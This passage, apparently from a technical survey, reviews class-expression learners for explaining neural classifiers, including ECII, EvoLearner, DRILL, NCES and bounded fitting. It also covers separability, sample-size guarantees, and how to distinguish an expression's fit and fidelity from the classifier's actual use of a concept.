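One of the two trivial expressions, ⊤ and ⊥, always has an accuracy of at least 0.5, so ECII's average α₃ of 0.416 on ADE20K I is worse than a trivial answer. Sarker and Hitzler do not list the group sizes for ADE20K II, but they took the settings from the 2017 paper. The expression ⊤ averages 0.413 across the four larger tests in that paper, which is exactly what DL-Learner's approximate reasoner scored on ADE20K II, so these are probably the same four tests. The better of ⊤ and ⊥ averages 0.671 on them, almost the same as ECII's 0.673.

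ECII's clear success is on ADE20K III, where it scored 0.937, well above the 0.625 that ⊥ would probably score. DL-Learner found only the trivial ∃imageContains.⊤ there and returned the same expression on ADE20K IV. On ADE20K IV, ECII's score of 0.660 is only slightly above that of ⊥, and it falls below ⊥ when ECII keeps the classes common to both groups.

The α₃ comparison puts ECII at a disadvantage because it uses the score of DL-Learner's best expression but averages ECII's scores over up to five expressions that tied for the highest α₂. On one of the ADE20K I problems, an ECII expression scored 1.0 with the full reasoner, while DL-Learner's best scored 0.88. A user who sees only α₂ cannot tell which of the tied expressions scored 1.0. Sarker and Hitzler suggest passing the best candidates to a full reasoner at the end, which would take only a few calls. This was not feasible for ADE20K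 IV, where the reasoner could not score ECII's solutions within three hours.

They also gave DL-Learner's approximate reasoner the same running time as ECII and compared their α₂ scores. ECII scored higher on all four ADE20K problems, for example 0.930 against 0.375 on ADE20K III. DL-Learner scored higher on the two family problems, with 1.000 and 0.875 against ECII's 0.799 and 0.733, which contradicts the paper's claim that ECII always outperforms this version of DL-Learner.

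### Starting from the data

Ontolearn, a Python library by Demir and colleagues, includes nine recent algorithms, among them most of the later learners. It can use standard reasoners such as HermiT and Pellet. Graphs with more than 10⁸ statements are difficult to load into memory, so Ontolearn can also translate an expression into a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs, and have a database find the expression's members. Unless the database does some reasoning, the query finds only recorded facts, so users first have to add whatever follows from the TBox.

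EvoLearner, one of the algorithms in the library, builds its starting expressions from random walks through the graph, rather than starting from ⊤. Each walk begins at a positive example, and EvoLearner turns the path into an expression. In the kitchen example, a walk from photograph p1 to the stove and the table might give ∃contains.Stove ⊓ ∃contains.Table. Every starting expression therefore describes links that occur in the data. Heindorf, Blübaum and colleagues (2021) point out in *EvoLearner* that a person in DBpedia can have over 100 different properties, most of which rarely appear in the data. A refinement search tries all of these properties and their combinations.

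The program generates 800 such expressions and evolves them over 200 generations. In each generation it holds small tournaments, from which the fittest expressions go forward. It then swaps parts between pairs of expressions and occasionally replaces a part with a random one. The fitness of an expression is

2,048 × accuracy − length,

so an extra symbol pays for itself if it raises accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. CELOE's default settings ask for roughly ten.

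This process evaluates up to 160,000 expressions, far too many for a full reasoner. Like ECII, EvoLearner uses a reasoner once to find the members of each atomic class, then treats everything else as false and evaluates expressions with set operations. Its accuracy is therefore comparable to α₂, and it does not check α₃.

Heindorf and colleagues tested EvoLearner on nine datasets, eight of them from SML-Bench, a standard collection of problems for learning from structured data. With five minutes per run, it had a higher F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than CELOE on eight of the nine. But CELOE was a weak baseline on some of them, scoring little or no higher than ⊤, the concept that covers every individual. CELOE scored 0.71 on the carcinogenesis data, 0.64 on the mammography data and 0.74 on NCTRER, a set of chemical compounds. The F1-scores of ⊤, calculated from the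 group sizes, are 0.70, 0.63 and 0.74.

Much of EvoLearner's advantage also comes from choosing the numeric thresholds that best separate the two groups. Without numeric and true-or-false properties, its F1-score on the hepatitis data fell from 0.79 to 0.46. A list of objects in a photograph has no such properties, so the two datasets without them, family and lymphography, are a better guide to that case. On the family data, starting from random walks raised the F1-score from 0.87 to 1.00. On the lymphography data, which have no roles either, it made almost no difference (0.83 and 0.84).

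### Learning where to search

CELOE's score depends on an expression's current accuracy and length, which poorly predict how useful further refinements will be, as with ∃hasCar.⊤ in the train puzzle. *Neuro-Symbolic Class Expression Learning* (Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, 2023) describes DRILL, which replaces the score with a neural network's estimate of how much a refinement will eventually help.

The network is trained by deep Q-learning on problems that the program generates. To make a problem, the program refines ⊤ at random until it reaches an expression of up to five symbols. It uses members of that expression as positive examples and an equal number of other individuals as negative ones. During training, each refinement receives a reward based on CELOE's score, and a perfect expression receives the maximum. The network learns to predict the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting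 for less.

In tests on 390 problems from four datasets, DRILL reached a solution at least 2.7 times faster than the learners in DL-Learner. Its network ranks each refinement using the individuals that belong to it, so the program still has to retrieve the members of every candidate. Each expression is therefore checked as usual, and DRILL saves time only by exploring fewer expressions.

*Learning Concept Lengths Accelerates Concept Learning in ALC* (Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network only to predict the length of the solution. The learner then uses this prediction to prune its search.

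### Writing the expression without a search

*Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (2021) replaces the search with neural networks, called NCES, that take the positive and negative examples as input and output an expression. Zhang and colleagues say this treats concept learning as a translation problem. Each individual enters the network as a vector that summarises its place in the knowledge graph. The training data are random expressions from the same graph, each paired with some individuals that belong to it and some that do not.

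The networks are small, with about 0.6 to 1.2 million parameters, and training took 7 to 73 minutes depending on the dataset. Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues (2024) state in *ROCES* that trained networks of this kind are hundreds of times faster than search-based learners. The training is specific to one knowledge graph, so it is worthwhile when the same graph is used for thousands of runs, as in the study of a network's hidden neurons.

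The network only predicts an expression, so its output may fit the examples badly. Retrieving the expression's members once is enough to check the fit, but this step is separate from the synthesis.

Kouagou and colleagues also found that these networks perform poorly when a problem has only a few examples, because most of their training problems have many. This matters for tests as small as the 2017 one, which had three photographs on each side. ROCES therefore trains on random subsets of the examples and favours small ones. With 40 positive examples and steps of ten, the probability is 48% for a subset of 10, 24% for 20, 16% for 30 and 12% for all 40. The trained network does better than its predecessors on problems with unfamiliar numbers of examples.

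### Smaller graphs and stored answers

Any of these learners will also run faster on a smaller graph. OntoSample, a companion library to Ontolearn, selects part of the graph before learning starts. Demir and colleagues report substantial speed-ups with little loss in predictive performance. OntoSample's page on PyPI, the Python package index, gives commands for reproducing the results with sampling sizes such as 0.25 and 0.10.

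Sampling the graph affects explanations in the same way as an annotator missing objects, so accuracy calculated on the sample is provisional until someone recalculates it on the whole graph.

Caching keeps the whole graph and stores the answers to earlier queries. A simple cache helps only when the learner repeats a query for the same expression. The cache by Kamdem Teyou and colleagues also uses subsumption. Every member of ∃contains.Stove is a member of ∃contains.⊤, so if the cache already holds the members of ∃contains.⊤, the reasoner needs to check only those individuals to find the members of ∃contains.Stove. Testing for subsumption in general would take too long, so the program looks for a few patterns that guarantee it, such as C ⊓ D ⊑ C and ∃r.C ⊑ ∃r.⊤. The program also builds new answers from stored ones, computing the members of C ⊔ D as the union of two stored sets and the members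 of ¬C as all individuals outside the stored set for C.

The cache shortened OCEL's average running time on the carcinogenesis data from more than 100 seconds to under 20, and CELOE's on Vicodi, a graph about European history, from about 135 seconds to about 100. It did not speed up EvoLearner, which rarely queries the reasoner about the same expression twice. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as up to one order of magnitude, but its introduction gives up to three for learning. The running times above support at most the abstract's figure.

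Kamdem Teyou and colleagues argue that every individual the cache returns satisfies the expression. This is true under the closed-world reading. Under OWL's semantics, however, an individual outside the stored set for C might still be a C, so the cache can give a different answer from the reasoner it replaces. α₂ and α₃ differ in the same way.

### Current scores

*Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2026) contains the most recent comparison. It covers EvoLearner, TDL (a decision-tree learner) and the paper's own program, which looks for a fitting expression of size 1, then size 2, and so on. Each program had five minutes per run. The table gives F1-scores on held-out examples, with the average expression size in brackets. The ⊤ column follows from the group sizes that Heindorf and colleagues list.

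| Dataset | ⊤ | EvoLearner | TDL | Bounded fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.70 | 0.71 (5.5) | 0.62 (880) | 0.73 (6.0) |
| Hepatitis | 0.58 | 0.77 (4.5) | 0.83 (1,437) | 0.81 (5.0) |
| Lymphography | 0.71 | 0.84 (17.4) | 0.82 (112) | 0.83 (10.0) |
| Mammographic | 0.63 | 0.78 (3.2) | 0.69 (5,781) | 0.81 (9.1) |
| Premier League | 0.66 | 1.00 (5.0) | 0.47 (298) | 0.97 (2.0) |
| Pyrimidine | 0.67 | 0.91 (6.4) | 0.82 (15.9) | 0.95 (5.9) |

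EvoLearner and bounded fitting find expressions that are short enough to read and clearly beat ⊤ on five of the six datasets. On the carcinogenesis data, no program does much better than ⊤, which scores 0.71 according to Funk and colleagues. TDL has the highest score on the hepatitis data, but its expression has 1,437 symbols, which is too long to use as an explanation. TDL is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it cannot use numeric values.

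Funk and colleagues left out DRILL, NCES and ROCES because these need separate training, which makes a fair comparison difficult. They also found that TDL reported wrong accuracies in version 0.9.2 of Ontolearn, and used a later development version instead. It is safer to recalculate a score from such a library, using the expression's members, than to rely on the reported one.

A fast learner can still return a trivial answer if the ontology does not describe what separates the examples. *MAECO-Lite* (2026), a paper on an ontology for malware analysis, reports that OCEL and CELOE both returned ∃triggeredSignature.⊤ with an existing malware ontology. This expression classifies everything that triggered at least one warning signature as malware. It has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.49 and an F1-score of 0.66. With the paper's new ontology, four learners had F1-scores between 0.62 and 0.84,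 so the weakest scored below the trivial expression.

### Tests on classifiers

Hardly any of these results concern a classifier's decisions. The SML-Bench labels record facts, such as whether a compound causes cancer or a footballer is a goalkeeper. For DRILL and the cache, the researchers generated the problems from expressions, so a perfect solution always exists. A network's decisions may not match any expression exactly, and a learner that quickly solves the generated problems may do much worse in that case.

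Sarker and Hitzler's ADE20K tests come closer in their material because they use annotated photographs, but the examples are based on scene labels rather than a network's outputs. Researchers have since used ECII to explain hidden neurons. Demir and colleagues mention EDGE, a 2024 framework that explains graph neural networks with class expressions, as one use of Ontolearn. Those networks classify the nodes of a knowledge graph, so the learner and the classifier use the same graph and nobody has to annotate the inputs first.

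## When does a separating expression exist, and when will it hold for new cases?

When a learner returns an imperfect expression, it may have missed a better one, or no better one may exist. In the simplest case where none exists, the knowledge graph records only a stove and a table for each of two photographs, but the classifier labels one "kitchen" and the other "not kitchen". Any expression that covers the first photograph also covers the second. The classifier may have reacted to the lighting, which the knowledge graph doesn't record.

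### Bisimulation

Two individuals can have different records and still be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that photograph p contains one box and photograph n contains two:

contains(p, box1), Box(box1)

contains(n, box2), contains(n, box3), Box(box2), Box(box3)

ALC has operators for "some" and "only" but none for counting, so no ALC expression separates p from n. Logicians prove this with a bisimulation, a set S of pairs of individuals that meets three conditions for every pair (x, y) in S:

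- x and y belong to the same atomic classes.
- If x has a link to some x′, then y has a link with the same role to some y′, and (x′, y′) is also in S.
- The same holds in the other direction, from y to x.

Here S = {(p, n), (box1, box2), (box1, box3)} works. Under the closed-world reading, some ALC expression fits all the examples in a finite graph if and only if no bisimulation pairs a positive example with a negative one. In a star-shaped graph like that of the warehouse photographs, two photographs are bisimilar when they contain the same kinds of object, regardless of how many there are of each.

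A program can find all bisimilar individuals quickly. It groups individuals by their atomic classes, then splits any group whose members have links to different groups, and repeats the splitting until nothing changes. Adding up the errors that no ALC expression can avoid in each group gives an upper limit on coverage accuracy before any search begins. For example, if ten photographs are bisimilar and the classifier accepts seven of them, every ALC expression gets at least three of the ten wrong.

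### What the logic and the ontology can separate

Missing facts make the question harder under the open-world reading. Funk, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Description Logic Concepts*, distinguish two kinds of separation. In ordinary separation, the definition of concept induction used so far, the knowledge base must not entail that any negative example belongs to C. In strong separation, it must entail that every negative example belongs to ¬C. In the kitchen example, ∃contains.Stove separates the photographs but does not separate them strongly, because the knowledge base does not rule out an unrecorded stove in the bedrooms. They also study definability, where the negative examples are all the individuals in the ABox outside P.

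Their examples, about authors, show how the answer depends on the logic, the ontology and the choice of positives. IJCAI is an artificial intelligence conference, and AIJ is a journal in the same field. ALCQ adds counting to ALC, ALCI adds inverse roles (links followed backwards), and ALCQI adds both.

| Positive examples | Negative example | Separating expression |
|---|---|---|
| one author of an IJCAI paper, one of an AIJ paper | author of a graphic novel | ∃authorOf.(IJCAIpub ⊔ AIJpub) in ALC, none in EL |
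| the same, with axioms that make both authors AI researchers | the same | AIResearcher, even in EL |
| author of two works | author of one work | "author of at least two things" in ALCQ, none in ALC or ALCI |
| author of one work | author of two works | none, even in ALCQI |

The last row fails because "author of at most one thing" does not follow from the recorded facts. Photographs can have the same problem. Suppose the only object recorded for a positive photograph is a stove, while a negative one has a stove and a bed. Everything known about the first is then also true of the second, so without further axioms, no ALC expression separates them. If their labels were swapped, ∃contains.Bed would separate them. An annotator who overlooks one object in a positive photograph can therefore make separation impossible.

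For ALCI, Funk and colleagues turn this observation into a general test for each negative example. For every positive example, they write everything on record that connects to it as one query, as KGrules-H does in its second step, and then join these queries with "or". A separating expression exists exactly when the knowledge base does not entail that the negative example satisfies the combined query. Adding axioms to the ontology can only add entailments, so it never makes separation possible in ALCI where it was impossible before.

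In ALC, adding an axiom to the ontology can make a separating expression possible. Suppose a museum exhibits one of two otherwise identical pictures. An ALC expression cannot describe the link from the picture back to the museum, but an axiom that anything exhibited is an artwork places only the exhibited picture in the class Artwork, which then separates the two.

### How hard it is to find out

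Funk and colleagues also prove how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a separating expression exists:

| Ontology | Expression | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ALC, ALCI or ALCQ | the same logic | NExpTime-complete |
| ALCQI | ALCQI | ExpTime-complete |
| EL | EL | ExpTime-complete |
| ELI (EL with inverse roles) | ELI | undecidable |
| ALC, ALCI, ALCQ or ALCQI | EL or ELI | undecidable |

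In the worst case, the time needed to solve an ExpTime-complete problem grows exponentially with the size of the input, and NExpTime-complete problems are probably harder still. No program can always stop with the right answer to an undecidable problem, so a learner for ELI cannot both stop on every input and find a solution whenever one exists. Surprisingly, the problem is harder for the smaller logics. Without "or", an expression has to state what all the positive examples have in common, and finding this can take unlimited work.

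Strong separation in ALC and ALCI is easier to decide (ExpTime-complete), though fewer examples satisfy it. The 2019 paper also claimed that ordinary separation becomes much easier when the ontology is fixed and only the facts vary. Jung, Lutz and colleagues corrected this for ALCI in *Logical Separability of Incomplete Data under Ontologies* (2020), showing that the problem stays NExpTime-complete. They also point out that ALCI can separate any examples that full first-order logic can, if the expression may use class names from outside the knowledge base. Such an expression would make a poor explanation, because the extra names mean nothing to a reader.

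Someone who wants an explanation may prefer to restrict the vocabulary instead, for instance by excluding the scene label "kitchen". *Separating Positive and Negative Data Examples by Concepts and Formulas* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) shows that in ALCI it is still decidable whether a separating expression exists using a chosen set of names, if helper names are again allowed.

Most practical learners avoid these difficulties by treating missing facts as false. Funk and colleagues (2026) prove that a program can then find an expression with the highest possible accuracy in polynomial time, even in ALCQI with numeric comparisons.

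### Why a perfect fit is weak evidence

If a hundred photographs are labeled by coin toss and no two are bisimilar, some ALC expression still fits the labels perfectly under the closed-world reading. The learner can build one by describing each of the fifty or so positive photographs with enough conditions to exclude every negative one, then joining the descriptions with "or". The resulting expression lists the positive examples one by one, and the same method would produce a perfect score for any other set of labels.

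Funk and colleagues measured how well such expressions generalise. On the hepatitis data, their polynomial-time method produced expressions that averaged 53,270 symbols and had an F1-score of 0.53 on held-out examples, below the 0.58 of ⊤. Their size-limited search produced expressions of five symbols that scored 0.81. But on the Premier League data, where a short description exists, the polynomial-time method produced expressions that averaged 23 symbols and scored 1.00.

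### How a limit on size helps

A short expression that fits many examples is better evidence, because there are few short expressions and most of them would have failed. Suppose that an expression is wrong on more than a share ε of all inputs. The chance that it fits m randomly drawn examples is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are H candidate expressions, the chance that any such bad one fits all the examples is at most H · e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

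m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The table applies this formula to SUMO's 4,558 classes, with an error of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

| Form of the expression | Number of candidates | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| ∃contains.A | 4,558 | 115 |
| ∃contains.(A ⊓ B) | 10.4 million | 192 |
| ∃contains.(A₁ ⊔ … ⊔ A₂₀) | about 6 × 10⁵⁴ | 1,292 |

Adding a second class multiplies the number of candidates by more than two thousand but requires only 77 more examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of H. The six photographs in the 2017 warehouse test are far too few for any such guarantee, even for ∃contains.Road.

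These figures apply to expressions that fit every example. If the best expression makes some mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality, the corresponding standard bound, requires 606 examples for the first row to ensure that coverage accuracy is within ten percentage points of the true accuracy.

### Bounded fitting

The person running the learner seldom knows in advance how long the expression should be. Bounded fitting starts with the shortest:

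```
for k = 1, 2, 3, …:
    if some expression of size k fits P and N:
        return it
```

ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, introduced this method to description logics. They prove that it is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner, which means that with enough random examples it returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, an expression whose error is at most ε. The number of examples grows in proportion to the size of the correct expression and only with the logarithm of the number of class and role names. A heuristic search with a length penalty also favours short expressions, but nobody has proved that it has this guarantee.

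Funk, Jung and Voellmer (2025), in *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC*, extend the method to ALC. Deciding whether a fitting expression of a given size exists is NP-complete, even with one positive and one negative example. They therefore use a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to set variables to true or false so that a set of conditions holds. Some variables specify which operator or class name goes at each point of the expression's syntax tree. Others record which individuals belong to each part of the expression. The conditions require these memberships to follow the meaning of the operators, and the whole expression to include every positive example and no negative example.

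In the kitchen example, no single class name fits, so the solver finds no expression of size 1. At size 2, it finds ∃contains.Stove, which satisfies all the conditions ("∃contains" counts as one symbol). The search stops there and never reaches ∀contains.¬Bed, which has size 3. If several expressions of the same size fit, as with roads, windows and buildings in the warehouse test, the solver returns any one of them.

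The number of conditions is the main practical problem. The carcinogenesis data have 19,221 individuals and 133 class names, so at size 4, specifying what the class names mean takes more than ten million conditions by itself. But only 105 different combinations of classes occur, and grouping individuals by combination reduces the number of conditions to 209,628.

Funk and colleagues use bisimulation in their 2026 version to shrink the data before the search. For ALC, this reduces the hepatitis data from 6,812 individuals to 9 and cuts the time to search all sizes up to 8 from 36.9 seconds to 1.6. Adding numeric comparisons distinguishes more individuals, so 3,720 remain and the search takes 502 seconds. With counting and inverse roles as well, no individuals merge and the search takes about two and a half hours.

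If no expression fits, the basic loop never ends. Both versions therefore have an approximate mode, which searches for an expression that classifies at least m examples correctly, raises m until the solver fails, and then moves on to the next size.

Funk and colleagues tested the 2025 program on 45 problems about family relationships, each with a known perfect solution. It solved all of them and was faster than CELOE and EvoLearner. Another learner, SParCEL, was faster on many problems but failed on five. The 2026 program was more accurate than EvoLearner and TDL on all 120 problems that Funk and colleagues built to require counting.

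Bounded fitting suits some expressions better than others. In one comparison, ten Cate and colleagues tested SPELL, their bounded fitting program for EL, against ELTL, a refinement learner in DL-Learner. SPELL timed out after ten minutes on a chain of 18 nested roles, which took ELTL a second. ELTL timed out on ∃r.(A₁ ⊓ … ⊓ A₁₀), which took SPELL less than a second. Descriptions of photographs are usually more like the second expression, with many classes and few nested roles.

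### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee fails for learners that always return the most specific fitting expression, the most general one, or the one with the fewest nested roles, as ten Cate and colleagues prove for EL and Funk and colleagues prove for ALC. The number of examples these learners need can grow faster than any polynomial. The result for EL matters because the 2019 paper had described logics without "or" as not prone to overfitting. It also weakens the case for always keeping the most specific rule, as Dervakos and colleagues do.

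In the proof for nested roles, every example has a chain of n links, each with role r or s. Each sequence of r and s occurs in one positive and one negative example, and the positive example also has a chain of n + 1 links with role t. The correct expression is "has a chain of n + 1 t-links". A learner that minimises nesting instead lists the r/s chains of its positive examples, because those chains are one link shorter. The resulting expression classifies both examples with the same sequence the same way, so it misclassifies half the examples.

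Whether a search has the guarantee can also depend on its refinement operator. Ten Cate and colleagues compare two operators for EL in a search that tries every refinement level by level. The search has the guarantee if the operator returns all specialisations up to a certain size, but not if it returns only those with nothing between them and the starting expression. It is not known whether real learners with complicated heuristics have the guarantee, though ELTL did as well as SPELL in a small test. Both reached a median accuracy of about 0.8 on unseen examples after 5 training examples and 0.98 after 75.

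Funk and colleagues prove that bounded fitting keeps its guarantee with counting if the largest number allowed rises suitably with the size of the expression. With numeric properties, it can lose that guarantee. Suppose the graph records the area of every object in pixels. "Contains an object with an area of exactly 5,214 pixels" is a short expression, but if each photograph contains enough objects, any group of photographs, even one chosen by coin toss, may share an area that no other photograph contains. Limiting either the number of different values or the number of links per individual restores the guarantee.

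No polynomial-time learner for ALC can have the guarantee unless RSA encryption can be broken in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt. The fast method that produced the 53,270-symbol expressions therefore almost certainly lacks the guarantee.

### How the examples were drawn

All these guarantees assume that the examples are independent random draws and that new cases come from the same distribution. The PAC results also assume that some expression in the chosen logic matches every label. A network's decisions may not follow any such expression, and even when they do, a missing annotation can break the assumption.

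The explanation studies described so far mostly do not meet these conditions. Sarker and colleagues chose their warehouse photographs and the contrasting scenes by hand. Their 2020 tests used something closer to a random sample, but only from a few kinds of scene. Studies of hidden neurons select images that strongly activate a neuron. The 43 images used by Dervakos and colleagues include cases chosen because they are near the border between classes, so the formula above does not apply to the set.

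Even a random sample supports conclusions only about inputs drawn from the same distribution. If pines are rare among those inputs, an expression can be wrong about every pine and still have a low overall error rate. In CLEVR-Hans3, an expression fitted to the validation images could have a valid guarantee for images like those and still fail on the test images, where the large cubes are no longer always gray.

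Someone with access to the classifier can avoid much of the difficulty by testing the expression on fresh inputs drawn at random after the search has finished. The length of the expression and how the learner found it then don't matter. If the expression correctly predicts the classifier's output on all 29 of 29 such inputs, its error is at most 10% with 95% confidence, since an expression with a larger error would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

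## Does the expression describe the model or only the data?

An expression that matches a classifier's output on all 29 new inputs predicts that output well, but the classifier may still be reacting to something else that occurs in the same inputs. Someone who offers an induced expression as an explanation could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
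|---|---|---|
| Fit | the expression separates the examples that the learner received | coverage accuracy on those examples, sorted by the classifier's output |
| Fidelity | the expression predicts the classifier's output on new inputs | agreement between the two on inputs that played no part in the search |
| Use | the classifier's output depends on what the expression names | change that one thing, keep the rest, and see whether the output changes |

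A classifier can use a concept even if the expression naming that concept does not have high fidelity. For example, a network that outputs "kitchen" whenever it detects a stove, a sink or a refrigerator uses stoves, but ∃contains.Stove misses every kitchen without one. An expression can also have high fidelity when the classifier does not use the concept it names.

### Wolves, dogs and snow

Suppose a classifier has to tell wolves from dogs. Snow appears in 45 of 50 wolf photographs and 5 of 50 dog photographs. The classifier has learned a shortcut and answers "wolf" exactly when there is snow. It therefore answers "wolf" for 45 wolves and 5 dogs, and "dog" for 45 dogs and 5 wolves. Its accuracy is 90%, which does not reveal the shortcut.

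| Examples sorted by | ∃contains.Snow | ∃contains.Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier's output | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| the true label | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The photographs, the knowledge graph and the learner are the same in both rows. Sorting by true label shows what photographs of wolves have in common, and the classifier does not affect the result. The 2017 warehouse test worked this way, using dataset labels in place of a network. Sarker and colleagues wanted to explain a network's activity "rather than the qualities of the input", but their experiment had no network, so their expressions could only describe the photographs.

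*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) draws the same distinction in causal terms. An image's pixels always cause the network's prediction, but they rarely cause the attribute it is meant to predict, such as whether the animal in a photograph is a wolf.

Sorting by the classifier's output is not enough if the annotations leave out the shortcut. If nobody annotated the snow, the learner returns ∃contains.Wolf with a score of 0.90, and a reader will conclude that the classifier recognises wolves and gets one animal in ten wrong. Testing on new photographs from the same source won't correct this, because wolves and snow will appear together in them too, and the expression will again match the classifier's output about 90% of the time. That figure correctly measures fidelity on unseen inputs, but the reader is still wrong about what the classifier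 uses.

A person could still discover the shortcut from the ten photographs on which the expression and the classifier disagree. They show five dogs in snow and five wolves on bare ground, and someone who compares them will probably notice it. A different mix of photographs would also help. With 25 wolves in snow, 25 wolves on bare ground, and the same numbers of dogs, ∃contains.Wolf agrees with the classifier on only 50 of the 100 photographs. ∃contains.Snow still agrees on all 100, if someone thinks to annotate snow.

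Even ∃contains.Snow could be wrong about what the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier responds to any large white area, and only snow provides one in these photographs. The expression then has perfect fit and fidelity, and a photograph of something like a dog on a white carpet would be needed to show the mistake.

### How well expressions predict graph neural networks

Several measurements of fidelity for class expressions concern graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and compute a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with those of its neighbours. The concept learner and the network can use the same graph, so the network is less likely to rely on information missing from the learner's data.

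Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, trained a network on three knowledge graphs to predict whether a person belongs to the largest group at a research institute (AIFB), whether a molecule causes mutations (Mutag), and which of two types a rock unit is (BGS). They took positive and negative examples from the network's predictions on the training data and gave them to CELOE and EvoLearner. They scored the resulting expressions against the network's predictions and again against the true labels. For comparison, they included PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which explain a prediction by picking out an important part of the input graph.

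The table gives the share of cases in which each method agreed with the network, averaged over five runs. The last column is an estimate of the higher of the scores for ⊤ and ⊥, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Dataset | CELOE | EvoLearner | PGExplainer | SubgraphX | ⊤ or ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | 0.739 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.57 |
| Mutag | 0.682 | 0.694 | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.66 |
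| BGS | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.65 |

The expressions contain information about the network on AIFB, hardly any on Mutag, and none on BGS, where an expression that covers nothing would have agreed with the network more often than they did. On BGS, both learners had a recall above 0.92 and a precision below 0.44, so their expressions covered nearly all the rock units that the network accepted and most of those it rejected. Sapkota and colleagues attribute the high recall of the logical methods to their greater expressiveness, such as their use of "or", but an expression that is too general also has high recall.

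The comparison with the other two methods is probably uneven. A class expression has to predict the network's output on its own, whereas a subgraph is not a rule and presumably gives a prediction only when the network is run on it. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) describes such a protocol for networks that predict missing links. An explainer selects a subgraph with a fixed number of edges, and the network has to find the right entity from that subgraph alone. The paper also notes that there is no consensus on how to evaluate explanations over knowledge graphs when the correct explanation is unknown.

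On Mutag, EvoLearner learned expressions from the network's predictions to explain the network, but they agreed slightly more often with the true labels (0.718) than with those predictions (0.694). Sapkota and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the dataset. The network's errors may also contribute, since it was right on only 72% of the validation data. If those errors are scattered, a short expression cannot reproduce them, which moves it away from the network's predictions and towards the true labels.

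Class expressions may still suit some networks better than subgraphs do. Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, argue that graph explanations are limited when a class has several sufficient explanations, and propose class expressions as a more expressive alternative. For example, if a network accepts molecules that contain either of two structures, a class expression can name both with "or", while a subgraph with only one leaves out the other.

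### When fidelity means overlap

A paper may report high "fidelity" but use the word in a different sense. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) explains a graph neural network that classifies molecules as mutagenic or nonmutagenic. A program called GNNExplainer highlights the atoms and bonds that most influence a prediction. DL-Learner then learns expressions from the whole molecules and from the highlighted parts alone.

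Their fidelity score applies to one expression and one molecule:

fidelity = (highlighted parts among those that make the expression true) / (all parts that make the expression true).

Fidelity measures the overlap between two explanations, the expression and the bonds that GNNExplainer highlights. For example, "contains a methyl group" is true of a molecule because of three bonds between a carbon atom and three hydrogen atoms. If GNNExplainer highlighted two of these bonds, the fidelity is 2/3. Himmelhuber and colleagues say they assume GNNExplainer represents the network's decisions correctly.

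They learned expressions from 530 molecules, tested them on another 800, and kept every expression that scored above 50% on the learning examples:

| Learned from | Class | Expressions | Average accuracy | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole molecules | mutagenic | 10 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| whole molecules | nonmutagenic | 5 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| highlighted parts | mutagenic | 4 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
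| highlighted parts | nonmutagenic | 7 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The molecules were split evenly between the two classifications, so ⊤ would have an accuracy of 0.50. Most of the expressions are barely more accurate than that, even though their overlap is above 0.80. An expression such as "contains a carbon atom" can have high overlap because carbon atoms are often among the highlighted parts, but it cannot separate the two classes because practically every organic molecule contains carbon.

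Himmelhuber and colleagues take the accuracy of 0.77 as a sign that expressions learned from the highlighted parts matter more for the decision. As they describe the procedure, however, those expressions had to distinguish highlighted parts from one another. GNNExplainer had used the network's predictions to choose those parts, so the task was different from predicting the network's output for a whole molecule.

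The ontology may also be too coarse for these molecules. When DL-Learner was used on its own to classify them, its single expression, "contains nitrogen dioxide or has three or more fused rings", classified 65.76% of them correctly, compared with 78% for the network trained on the same data.

The overlap was lower where the network made mistakes:

| Network's answer | Correct answers | Overlap when correct | Wrong answers | Overlap when wrong |
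|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutagenic | 371 | 0.96 | 29 | 0.66 |
| nonmutagenic | 374 | 0.82 | 26 | 0.44 |

Himmelhuber and colleagues see this as support for the score, because an explanation method should not make wrong predictions look credible. A low overlap could warn a user that a prediction may be wrong. But an explanation of the network also has to cover its mistakes, and these expressions match the highlighted evidence least well when the network is wrong. This would be expected if the expressions mostly describe what mutagenic molecules look like.

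DL-Learner's explanation "contains a phenanthrene structure" raises the same problem. Himmelhuber and colleagues call it a compelling example because phenanthrene, a compound of three fused rings, strongly indicates mutagenicity and cannot be identified in GNNExplainer's output. The chemistry makes the expression plausible as a statement about molecules, but it doesn't show that the network uses phenanthrene. They could have tested this by changing the rings and running the network again. *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods* (2022) applies the same method and overlap score to a network that analyses security alerts.

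### Scoring the explanation that people see

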